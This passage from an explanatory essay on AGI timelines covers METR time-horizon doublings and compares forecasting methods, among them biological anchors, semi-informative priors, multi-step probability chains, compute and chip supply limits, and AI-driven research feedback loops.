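Seven doublings take 2.3 years if each takes four months, and 4.1 years if each takes seven months, the average from 2019 to early 2025. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, once assumed a requirement of three years of work, but tripling the requirement adds only 1.6 doublings.

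| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Years at 4 months each | Years at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 1 year | 7.0 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 16 hours, 50% success | 3 years | 8.6 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 40 hours, 50% success | 1 year | 5.6 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 hours, 80% success | 1 year | 9.4 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| 3 hours, 80% success | 3 years | 11.0 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 16 minutes, 80% success, real work | 1 year | 12.9 | 4.3 | 7.5 |

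The 16-hour and three-hour figures describe the best systems of spring 2026, while the 40-hour figure dates from November. At four months per doubling, the first and third rows therefore both give a date in autumn 2028. Moving from the easiest assumptions in the table to the hardest adds less than six years.

The last row shows how much depends on the pace. If the 80% horizon on real work grew only as fast as the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures implies, it would double about every 19 months and take 20 years to reach a working year. This isn't a forecast, because a small change in the underlying success rates would change the result a great deal. But it does mean that a four-month doubling time from METR's tests can't simply be applied to dependable work inside companies. The pace may also speed up or slow down before the horizon has doubled seven times.

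Even a system with a one-year horizon might fall short of AGI, because it could complete long programming projects and still be unable to follow a film or learn a new job.

### Which abilities are still missing?

Hendrycks and colleagues consider long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Most systems don't change their internal weights after training, so they can use what someone tells them during a task but learn nothing lasting from it. A system capable of *continual learning* would keep improving from its work, as a new employee does over several months.

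Developers work around the problem by letting models take in very long texts or search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Results from late 2026 count against the strongest version of this claim. GPT-6 Astra completes some tasks that would take a person a week, and better context management alone raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%.

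But METR designs its tasks to be self-contained so that a newcomer can do them, which means they don't test whether a system could spend six months in a company and learn about its customers, its old code and its colleagues' preferences. If notes and searches can replace that kind of learning, memory may hardly delay AGI. If they can't, a system could reach very long horizons on METR's tasks and still be unable to take over an experienced person's job.

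Marcus stresses poor reliability more than any other weakness. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. GPT-5 scored zero out of four for avoiding invented facts. The best evidence that reliability improves along with everything else is METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. The figures from OpenAI's own research, which are more recent and closer to ordinary work, suggest that it does not.

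The evidence that models can't learn from a few examples has weakened the most. On the checklist, GPT-5 failed a task in which the player sorts cards by a hidden rule and hears only whether each choice was right. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar skill in a more complicated setting, and the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about half a year. But learning a profession is much harder than learning the rules of a small game, and the feedback is much less clear.

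In its November update, METR tested models on work whose quality is hard to check. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised, and that much more work was needed to understand such abilities. These are only two kinds of task, but choosing what to investigate and recognising a good argument are a large part of research.

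Whether a computer can check the answer doesn't fully explain why models do better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run the company's models, even though a program can test code more easily than it can judge a written explanation. The coding tasks may have been longer, or researchers may be quicker to accept a decent explanation than a nearly correct program.

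### Why one distance is not enough

METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose one field starts a hundred times behind software, a gap of 6.6 doublings, and every field improves at the same rate. With a doubling every four months, that field would reach the same horizon as software 2.2 years later. With a doubling every seven months, it would take almost four years. A forecast based on software could therefore be years too early for AGI, even if it is correct for software.

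Averages hide such differences, and so does looking only at the weakest ability. GPT-5 averaged 5.7 out of ten on the checklist, but its lowest score was zero. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its worst parts. By that standard, GPT-5 was no improvement on GPT-4, since both scored zero for memory storage, yet GPT-5 could do far more work. One ability can partly substitute for another. Long contexts, for example, can partly make up for missing memory, but nobody knows how far this can go.

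New models don't always improve on everything. In December 2026, the blogger Zvi judged in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is one user's opinion, but it illustrates how a system can score higher without getting closer to doing someone's job.

Which gaps between AI and human abilities matter depends on what one wants to predict. To replace people in nearly all cognitive work, a system needs every necessary ability, or a good enough substitute for any it lacks. A system that speeds up AI research might need only programming, mathematics and enough judgement to choose experiments, so it could arrive while its memory and vision were still well below human level.

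## How much more computing power and research might AGI need?

Tests of AI systems don't measure what it would take to build better ones, so some forecasters estimate how much compute or research AGI will require, and then work out when developers will have supplied it. Nobody has built AGI, so they have to base their estimates on a comparison with something else. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared it with the human brain.

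### Estimating the cost from the brain

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did once many copies were running. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, then when someone could pay for it.

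Her central estimate for the brain is about 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, to allow for the shortcomings of 2020 designs. She measured the model's computation per *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words.

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Cotra used the ratio of calculations to parameters in existing networks to estimate that her model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Models with more parameters need more training data, and she extrapolated from existing networks to estimate how much hers would need.

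She also needed an *effective horizon length*, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word, a second may be enough. For managing a long project, it might take months. The compute needed for training is then:

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times N$$

Here *F* is the FLOP per subjective second, *H* is the horizon in subjective seconds, and *N* is the number of horizons of data, which rises with the number of parameters. If *F* is 10^16, *H* is 30 seconds and the model needs one horizon of data per parameter, training takes about 10^32 FLOP.

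Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty because anything from one second to several years seemed plausible. She expected short-horizon models to handle customer-service calls and routine programming. But a transformative model might need abilities that evolution shaped over generations lasting years, and training those abilities could require a much longer horizon.

She also considered estimates based on a human lifetime, the human genome and the whole of evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of her report, gives the median and weight for each of these "anchors":

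| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of days to years | 10^37 | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

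Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all these figures were far too low.

The lifetime and evolution anchors show how much guesswork went into the table. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is ten thousand times higher, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and partly because the lower figure implied that the largest models of the time might already be transformative. For evolution, she supposed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

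For the second half of the forecast, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training runs would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the near-term chances were too high because the model left out obstacles such as regulation. She also thought the long-term chances were too low because researchers would probably find other routes to transformative AI.

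### Which inputs were wrong?

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Scott Alexander calls her original date in the 2050s no longer plausible in his 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. To find the mistake, he compares her inputs, and those of a later model based on hers, with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025. The forecasts for spending and hardware prices were close. Neither model accounted for companies running training for longer, so both slightly underestimated compute. The big error was in algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

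A simplified calculation shows how much each correction matters. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about 11.5 powers of ten higher.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 3.6-fold | 21 | 2041 |
| Algorithms improve 68% a year | 4.7-fold | 17 | 2037 |
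| Algorithms improve 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 12 | 2032 |
| All of Epoch AI's figures | 10.7-fold | 11 | 2031 |

The first date is earlier than Cotra's own median, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025 and gave some weight to much higher anchors. But the table supports Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast close to what the full set of corrections gives. (It also assumes that growth continues at the same pace until the gap closes, which may not happen.)

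The 68% in the second row comes from the study Cotra relied on most. It found that the compute image-recognition models needed to match the best model of 2012 halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time because researchers could work directly on a simple test like that, whereas nobody could yet test improvements on a transformative model. Later research suggested a shorter halving time instead, because algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the forecast.

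Alexander's corrected date of 2030 comes from Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, in which AI speeds up AI research. This change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. Adding the feedback loop therefore accounts for about ten of the 23 years, and correcting the inputs accounts for the other thirteen. Alexander is encouraged that 2030 matches current opinion, but current opinion could be wrong too, so the match isn't a test of the corrected model.

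A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten retrospective suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's original result, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little room to do this, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed. That is slightly too strong, since Cotra also knew of a 2013 study of six other areas and chose not to examine it in detail. The commenter added that her 2022 revision made about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. So the model could have produced an earlier date in several ways, but this doesn't show why she chose the inputs she did.

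The model's forecast was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attributed this to the use of single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. A range of values would have shown how strongly the date depended on each input. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's model or Davidson's.

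### Does compute matter if nobody knows the right design?

An older objection is that estimates of computing power are little help in predicting when AGI will arrive if nobody knows how to build it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this argument against Cotra. He expected a new approach to make her calculations irrelevant and AGI to arrive earlier than she predicted. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first.

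Alexander replies that no such approach had appeared by early 2026. Progress since 2020 has come mostly from larger training runs and steady improvements in algorithms, as Cotra expected. He says Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but thinks existing methods simply produced results faster than expected.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the new approach did appear. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer before they answer (*test-time compute*). Cotra's model couldn't account for this because it counted only the compute used in training. One reader replied that test-time compute had produced roughly two years of progress almost for free, but couldn't keep doing so because it soon costs more than hiring a person.

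Test-time compute exposes a gap in Cotra's method, but it's a weak example of what Yudkowsky predicted. Systems that use it are still large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and the biggest known error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra did include. The record since 2020 therefore counts against the claim that we can learn almost nothing from compute.

Compute may not be enough. If continual learning needs a design that nobody has found, developers could reach every anchor in the table and still not have AGI. This possibility makes late dates more likely, whereas Yudkowsky used the uncertainty about designs to argue for early ones.

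The anchors themselves have been tested less. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. That would put them past the lifetime anchor, but the next anchor is several hundred times higher. Nothing like another Industrial Revolution has followed, though such effects could lag years behind the model that causes them.

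Alexander thinks METR's results rule out a horizon of seconds, because models can already do tasks of that length and still aren't AGI. But METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience it takes during training to tell whether a change to the model improves it. A model might learn mostly from short exercises and still complete long tasks. Today's language models get much of their ability from predicting the next word, so the shorter horizons may be more realistic than Alexander thinks.

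The LessWrong post objects to averaging the anchors at all. A rough estimate can be quite accurate if each of its parts is off by only a factor of two, but not if one part has nothing to do with the answer. Nematodes account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, and the post doubts that their nervous systems have any bearing on how people became intelligent. In a 2020 review, the economist David Roodman also aimed his main criticism at Cotra's "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

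Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date. The objection about nematodes therefore matters little, but the forecast then depends on the middle anchor, and nobody has shown that AGI requires a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days.

### Can past failure predict future success?

Tom Davidson had earlier tried to forecast AGI without any theory of how to build it. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, he imagines someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year, this person learns how many researchers and how much compute the field has, and that AGI still doesn't exist. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is to arrive in the coming years.

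A rule by the mathematician Laplace gives a simple estimate of the chance of AGI. After *N* failed years of research, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*N* + 2). Research had failed for 64 years by the end of 2020, so the chance was 1 in 66 for 2021 and 20% by the end of 2036. But the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is far too high for such an ambitious goal.

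Davidson replaces the 2 with a number *m* that reflects how hard AGI looked at the start:

$$P(\text{AGI next year}) = \frac{1}{N + m}$$

If *m* is 100, the chance was 1 in 100 in the first year and 1 in 164 in 2021. To find the chance by 2036, one multiplies the chances of failure in each of the 16 years, and nearly everything cancels:

$$1 - \frac{163}{164} \times \frac{164}{165} \times \cdots \times \frac{178}{179} = 1 - \frac{163}{179} \approx 9\%$$

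The chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 5.6% after six more failures, from 2021 to 2026, mostly because fewer years remain. Failures matter even less if AGI looked very hard from the start. With *m* at 1,000, the first 64 failures reduce the yearly chance only from 0.10% to 0.094%.

The result depends mainly on *m*, which Davidson chose by comparing AGI with other achievements. Science has often reached very ambitious goals within decades, such as going from the first controlled aeroplane flights to a moon landing, so he wanted at least a 5% chance of AGI in the first 50 years, which requires an *m* of at most 1,000. He also counted only two technological changes as large as the one AGI would bring, the Neolithic and Industrial revolutions. Even after allowing for today's faster progress, that suggested an *m* of at least 100. He settled on about 300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

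Davidson then allowed for the field's rapid growth. The number of researchers in a typical scientific field grows about 4% a year, but in AI it was growing about 11%, so each calendar year counts as more than one attempt. Counting researchers this way raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%, and counting compute instead raises it to 15%. Davidson combined these estimates with others, including some chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance by 2036 (range 1–18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5–35%).

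Davidson's model treats research as a series of separate attempts, though a year without AGI still produces knowledge that helps later. He says that more realistic models gave similar results, since the choice of inputs matters more than the form of the equation. More seriously, he deliberately left out how capable AI systems are, so using his 8% as a final forecast today would mean ignoring all the evidence from tests of AI systems. The 8% is still useful as a starting point, because it shows how little 64 years of failure can prove. Davidson found that those years make it hard to justify a probability of AGI by 2036 above 15%, but don't on their own justify one below 5%.

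### Ten steps that must all succeed

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reached a far lower estimate by listing what has to happen first. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest, and the contest's judges gave AGI a 10–45% chance by 2043. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. Both thought AGI would probably arrive eventually.

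Their strict definition requires that AI be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a person would cost, and that companies have deployed it at scale by 2043. Each probability below is conditional on the steps above it having succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
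| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is:

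$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.16 \times 0.6 \times 0.46 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.4\%$$

The first five steps already bring the chance down to about 1%, so wars, regulation and other disruptions make less difference than the technical and industrial requirements.

Long chains like this tend to produce low probabilities. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35%. That is correct if each 90% assumes the earlier steps succeeded, but people easily forget to estimate it that way. If two steps each have a 50% chance on their own, multiplying them gives 25%, but if success at the first raises the chance of the second to 90%, the true figure is 45%. A chain can also leave out alternative routes. For example, AGI might not need to learn faster than people if a company could train one model slowly and then copy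 it a million times.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they kept the steps general enough to cover many routes. They also say their estimates allow for connections between steps. For instance, they expect a world close to AGI to build chip factories and power plants much faster than we do today. Some connections make AGI less likely, because governments that see it coming may regulate it heavily or even go to war.

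Their reply works better for some steps than for others. If the world has expanded chip production enough by 2043, a war over Taiwan can't have prevented it. The 70% probability of avoiding war should then be higher, unless Allyn-Feuer and Sanders already assumed peace when they estimated 46% for chip production. They acknowledge in a footnote that some steps might make more sense in another order, but they don't work through the alternatives.

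A larger disagreement concerns the cost of running AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. They allow that AGI might need much more or much less computing power than the brain, but their high estimate is a large part of why they give only a 16% chance of running it for under $25 an hour. Someone who accepted Cotra's figure might raise that chance to 80%, which would raise the final result from 0.4% to 2%.

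The definition of AGI matters almost as much. If AGI only has to do cognitive work, and need not yet be in use across the economy, the steps for robots and massive chip production no longer apply. Removing those steps and using the 80% for running costs raises the chance of AGI by 2043 to about 7%, with every other number in the table unchanged.

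## Could the past decade's rate of progress last another decade or longer?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 46% chance to a massive expansion of chip and power production by 2043. Most forecasts of AGI include a similar judgement about whether growth can continue, because AI has improved quickly while spending, chips, algorithms and research staff all grew exponentially. If one slows, the others may or may not make up for it.

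### What has been growing, and how fast?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects recent estimates for most of the inputs. The figures for spending and for compute per dollar come from Genewein and colleagues.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 4- to 5-fold |
| Spending on AI hardware | 2.5-fold |
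| Compute per dollar | 1.5-fold |
| Total computing power of AI chips | 3.3-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3- to 10-fold |
| Staff at the leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold |

The rows overlap because higher spending and cheaper compute together explain most of the growth in the size of training runs. The largest runs have also grown faster than the stock of chips, because companies devoted a rising share of their chips to them. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year while the stock grew 3.3-fold, their share would have to rise about sevenfold in ten years, which is possible only if it starts below about a seventh.

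Algorithms are the least certain input. The threefold estimate covers *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold. Researchers need to know how much compute went into each model to measure algorithmic progress, but few reliable figures exist for models released since 2024.

Some of the progress may also depend on models getting larger. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the best new ideas work only in very large models, algorithms can't keep improving at the same rate once models stop growing.

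### Ten more years

At four times the compute and three times the efficiency each year, effective compute grows over ten years by:

$$(4 \times 3)^{10} = 12^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{10}$$

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. GPT-4, released in 2023, could beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4 used about 300,000 times more effective compute than GPT-2. Two leaps of that size would make a factor of 90 billion, so the factor of 60 billion from ten more years at the current pace amounts to almost two leaps, or about one every five years.

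If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the decade's total gain is about 10^16, more than 100,000 times higher. But if they also improved tenfold a year between GPT-2 and GPT-4, that leap was much larger than 300,000-fold too, and the decade still contains about two leaps of that size. Counting in leaps therefore removes much of the uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve. We can't infer from the count how much more useful the next leap would make AI, or whether one or two would be enough for AGI.

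The total falls a long way if growth slows. Suppose that from some year on, compute grows by only 50% a year, a rate that 80,000 Hours considers possible. Algorithms might carry on improving threefold, or they might slow in proportion to compute, to about 1.4-fold. For the ten years from 2027 to 2036, this gives:

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Leaps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
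| No slowdown | 6 × 10^10 | 2.0 |
| Compute slows after 2030 | 2 × 10^8 | 1.5 |
| Compute and algorithms slow after 2030 | 2 × 10^6 | 1.1 |
| Compute and algorithms slow after 2028 | 5 × 10^4 | 0.9 |

If both slow after 2030, most of the decade's growth comes in its first four years. At the slower rates, a leap takes about 17 years instead of five.

### What runs short around 2030?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has projected that a model one leap beyond GPT-4 would cost about $10 billion to train. 80,000 Hours expects such a model to be possible by around 2028. If the cost then grew 2.5-fold a year, a single training run in 2036 would cost $15 trillion, more than a tenth of current world output. The computers for it would cost roughly ten times as much.

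Revenue could pay for some of this. The leading AI companies now earn about $100 billion a year between them. Their revenue grew 3-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. At the latest rate it would reach $10 trillion in under three years. But 80,000 Hours thinks systems that earned $10 trillion would be close to AGI, so revenue could probably fund another decade of growth only if AI had already come most of the way to AGI.

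Even with enough money, companies may be unable to buy enough chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all of the leading AI chips. It could expand their production quickly by giving them factory capacity that once served mobile phones, but they already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, output could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories. These need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which might be able to support growth of only about 20% a year from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, computing power would then grow by:

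$$1.2 \times 1.3 \approx 1.56$$

This is where the figure of roughly 50% a year comes from.

Power is a looser limit. Even if sales of AI chips stay at their current level, the chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold expansion by 2030 would take 40% or more. Building enough power plants for that would take time, and regulators or a shortage of skilled workers could delay it. However, electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford two or three times the usual price.

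Researchers may also become scarce. Each improvement in algorithms makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress has required a growing workforce. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and 3,000 in March 2025. If it doubled its staff every year for another ten years, it would employ three million people. 80,000 Hours expects the research workforce to grow easily until 2030 and more slowly after that, unless AI can do some of the work by then.

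Many people once expected progress to end sooner because developers would run out of text for training. Developers have largely avoided this by letting models solve problems with checkable answers and training the next model on the correct solutions. This method helps much less where nobody can quickly check the answer.

In the 80,000 Hours article, Benjamin Todd concludes that AI will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or see its progress slow significantly. He reasons that a discovery is most likely while the effort behind it is growing fastest, so if the next few years of rapid growth don't produce AGI, each later year has a lower chance of doing so. He puts roughly 40% on transformative AI within the next few years, 30% on reaching it more slowly but still before 2036, and 30% on everything else, and says his estimates can change by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

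A slowdown would delay AGI more if AGI is further away. If AGI needs one more leap, counted from the end of 2026, it would arrive in early 2032 at the current pace, or in 2034 if both compute growth and algorithmic progress slowed after 2030. If it needs two leaps, the same slowdown would delay it from 2037 to around 2052. Todd's inference is therefore strongest for people who already think AGI is several large steps away.

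### A model of what happens when compute slows

The last two rows of the table above assume that algorithms slow in proportion to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect this. They start from two equations:

$$Y = F(A \times C), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

In the first, a model's time horizon *Y* depends on its effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency *A* multiplied by training compute *C*. In the second, how fast algorithms improve depends on *E*, the compute that researchers use for experiments. A larger *β* means the difficulty of finding good ideas rises faster, and a larger *λ* means extra experiments help more.

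If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a fixed multiple of that rate, *λ*/*β*. Faster compute growth therefore raises the time horizon directly, through larger training runs, and indirectly, through better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues show that, because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

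So if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of time horizons halves too. Because the growth is exponential, halving its rate turns a fourfold increase into a twofold increase over the same period, and a horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen.

To test part of the model, they compared large and small versions of the same language models, which share algorithms but differ in training compute. Under the model, the horizon should rise in a straight line with compute when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the two families they examined, though the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They regard this as consistent with their theory but not decisive.

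They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, which grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown moves the projected date when AI can do one-month tasks with 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and delays the date for 80% success by seven years. The tasks AI can do with 80% success are shorter to begin with, so more of the growth in their length has to happen after the slowdown.

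The forecast of 2033 looks too late. By November 2026, the best model could complete tasks that take a person about a week, and horizons were doubling roughly every four months. A working month is only two doublings beyond a working week, so at that pace AI would complete month-long tasks in the summer of 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The forecast for 80% success is more plausible, because the horizon at that success rate was still only about three hours in September.

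The evidence for the link is also limited, because compute, spending and research staff all grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, so the data can't show which of them caused the progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the only bottleneck in research. They show that adding human researchers to the model changes little if growth in staff and compute slows together, as it might if money for both ran out. But they assume that AI won't do so much of the research that algorithmic progress speeds up while growth in compute slows.

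### Why might progress slow sooner, or take decades?

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. He argues that much of the recent improvement from reinforcement learning came from getting models to reason at greater length, which adds to the cost of each use. Reinforcement learning also began as a tiny part of training, so developers could increase it far faster than their total compute. 80,000 Hours reports that it now uses most of training compute, so from now on it can grow only as fast as the total.

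The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* makes a similar argument. It says that time horizons had begun to grow tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The prediction may be wrong only about the date, because easy increases in reinforcement learning have to run out eventually, but something else has kept the pace up so far.

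80,000 Hours describes Ege Erdil's *The case for multidecade AI timelines* (2025) as probably the most influential case against AGI arriving soon. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and around a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

Erdil looks for a trend that measures economic value, since no benchmark measures the ability to do every remote job. People worldwide earn roughly $20 trillion a year from work that could be done remotely. If chip designer Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling.

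The forecast depends almost entirely on whether revenue growth slows. By his method, the leading AI companies' revenue would rise from $100 billion now to $20 trillion in about three years at the 2026 growth rate, or in about 15 years if growth slows as he expects. AI revenue growth has sped up since he wrote, which is evidence against his forecast. But internet companies' revenue also grew quickly until the dot-com crash, so a few more years of fast growth wouldn't settle whether he is right.

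Erdil's other main argument is about the compute needed to run AI workers rather than to train them. Computers have the largest advantage over people at tasks the human brain did not evolve to do, such as arithmetic, and a smaller one at tasks that brains handle well, a pattern known as *Moravec's paradox*. He therefore expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to need about as much compute as the brains they replace. If each brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, matching all of humanity would take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP per second. Nvidia's data-centre chips provided only about 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024.

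At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Cunningham and colleagues report, AI chips would match the combined computing power of all human brains in 2031. If growth falls to 50% a year after 2028, they would match it around 2035 and reach Erdil's benchmark of ten times as much in about 2042. His forecast therefore fits the expected limits on chip production well. It is less clear why AI would need the computing power of all eight billion people to do remote work, when most of them don't have remote jobs, or why software couldn't become more efficient than a brain before then.

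In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four scenarios for AI in 2030. Progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates, and the OECD considers all four plausible. The resulting systems range from little better than those of 2025 to matching or surpassing people at most cognitive work. The gains of 2026 have already made the stalling scenario less likely, since progress would now have to stall at a higher level. The accelerating scenario depends largely on whether AI can speed up its own development.

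### Could AI research replace the missing growth?

AI systems already write code and run experiments at the companies that build them. If these systems improve the algorithms, the next models will be better researchers and may improve the algorithms even faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or compute, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. Having AI do all the research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

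They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. Each doubling also uses up some of the easier ideas, so research effort has to double for algorithms to keep improving at the same rate. The loop sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points of capability make research twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

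Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at around 9% per point since coding agents came into use. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

$$1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5 \approx 0.6$$

The first number is the return to research, which equals 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort are both estimated to have been tripling each year. The second is the productivity gain per index point, and the third converts algorithmic progress into index points. A result above 1 would mean self-sustaining acceleration. At 0.6, doubling algorithmic efficiency makes research only about 50% more productive, so more people and chips have to supply the rest of the growth in research effort.

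A loop of this strength still adds a lot to progress. Each 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. So if outside research effort grew by only 50% a year, algorithms could eventually improve about 2.7-fold a year, close to the present threefold. AI could then make up for most of the slowdown in research without an intelligence explosion, as long as its contribution stayed this strong.

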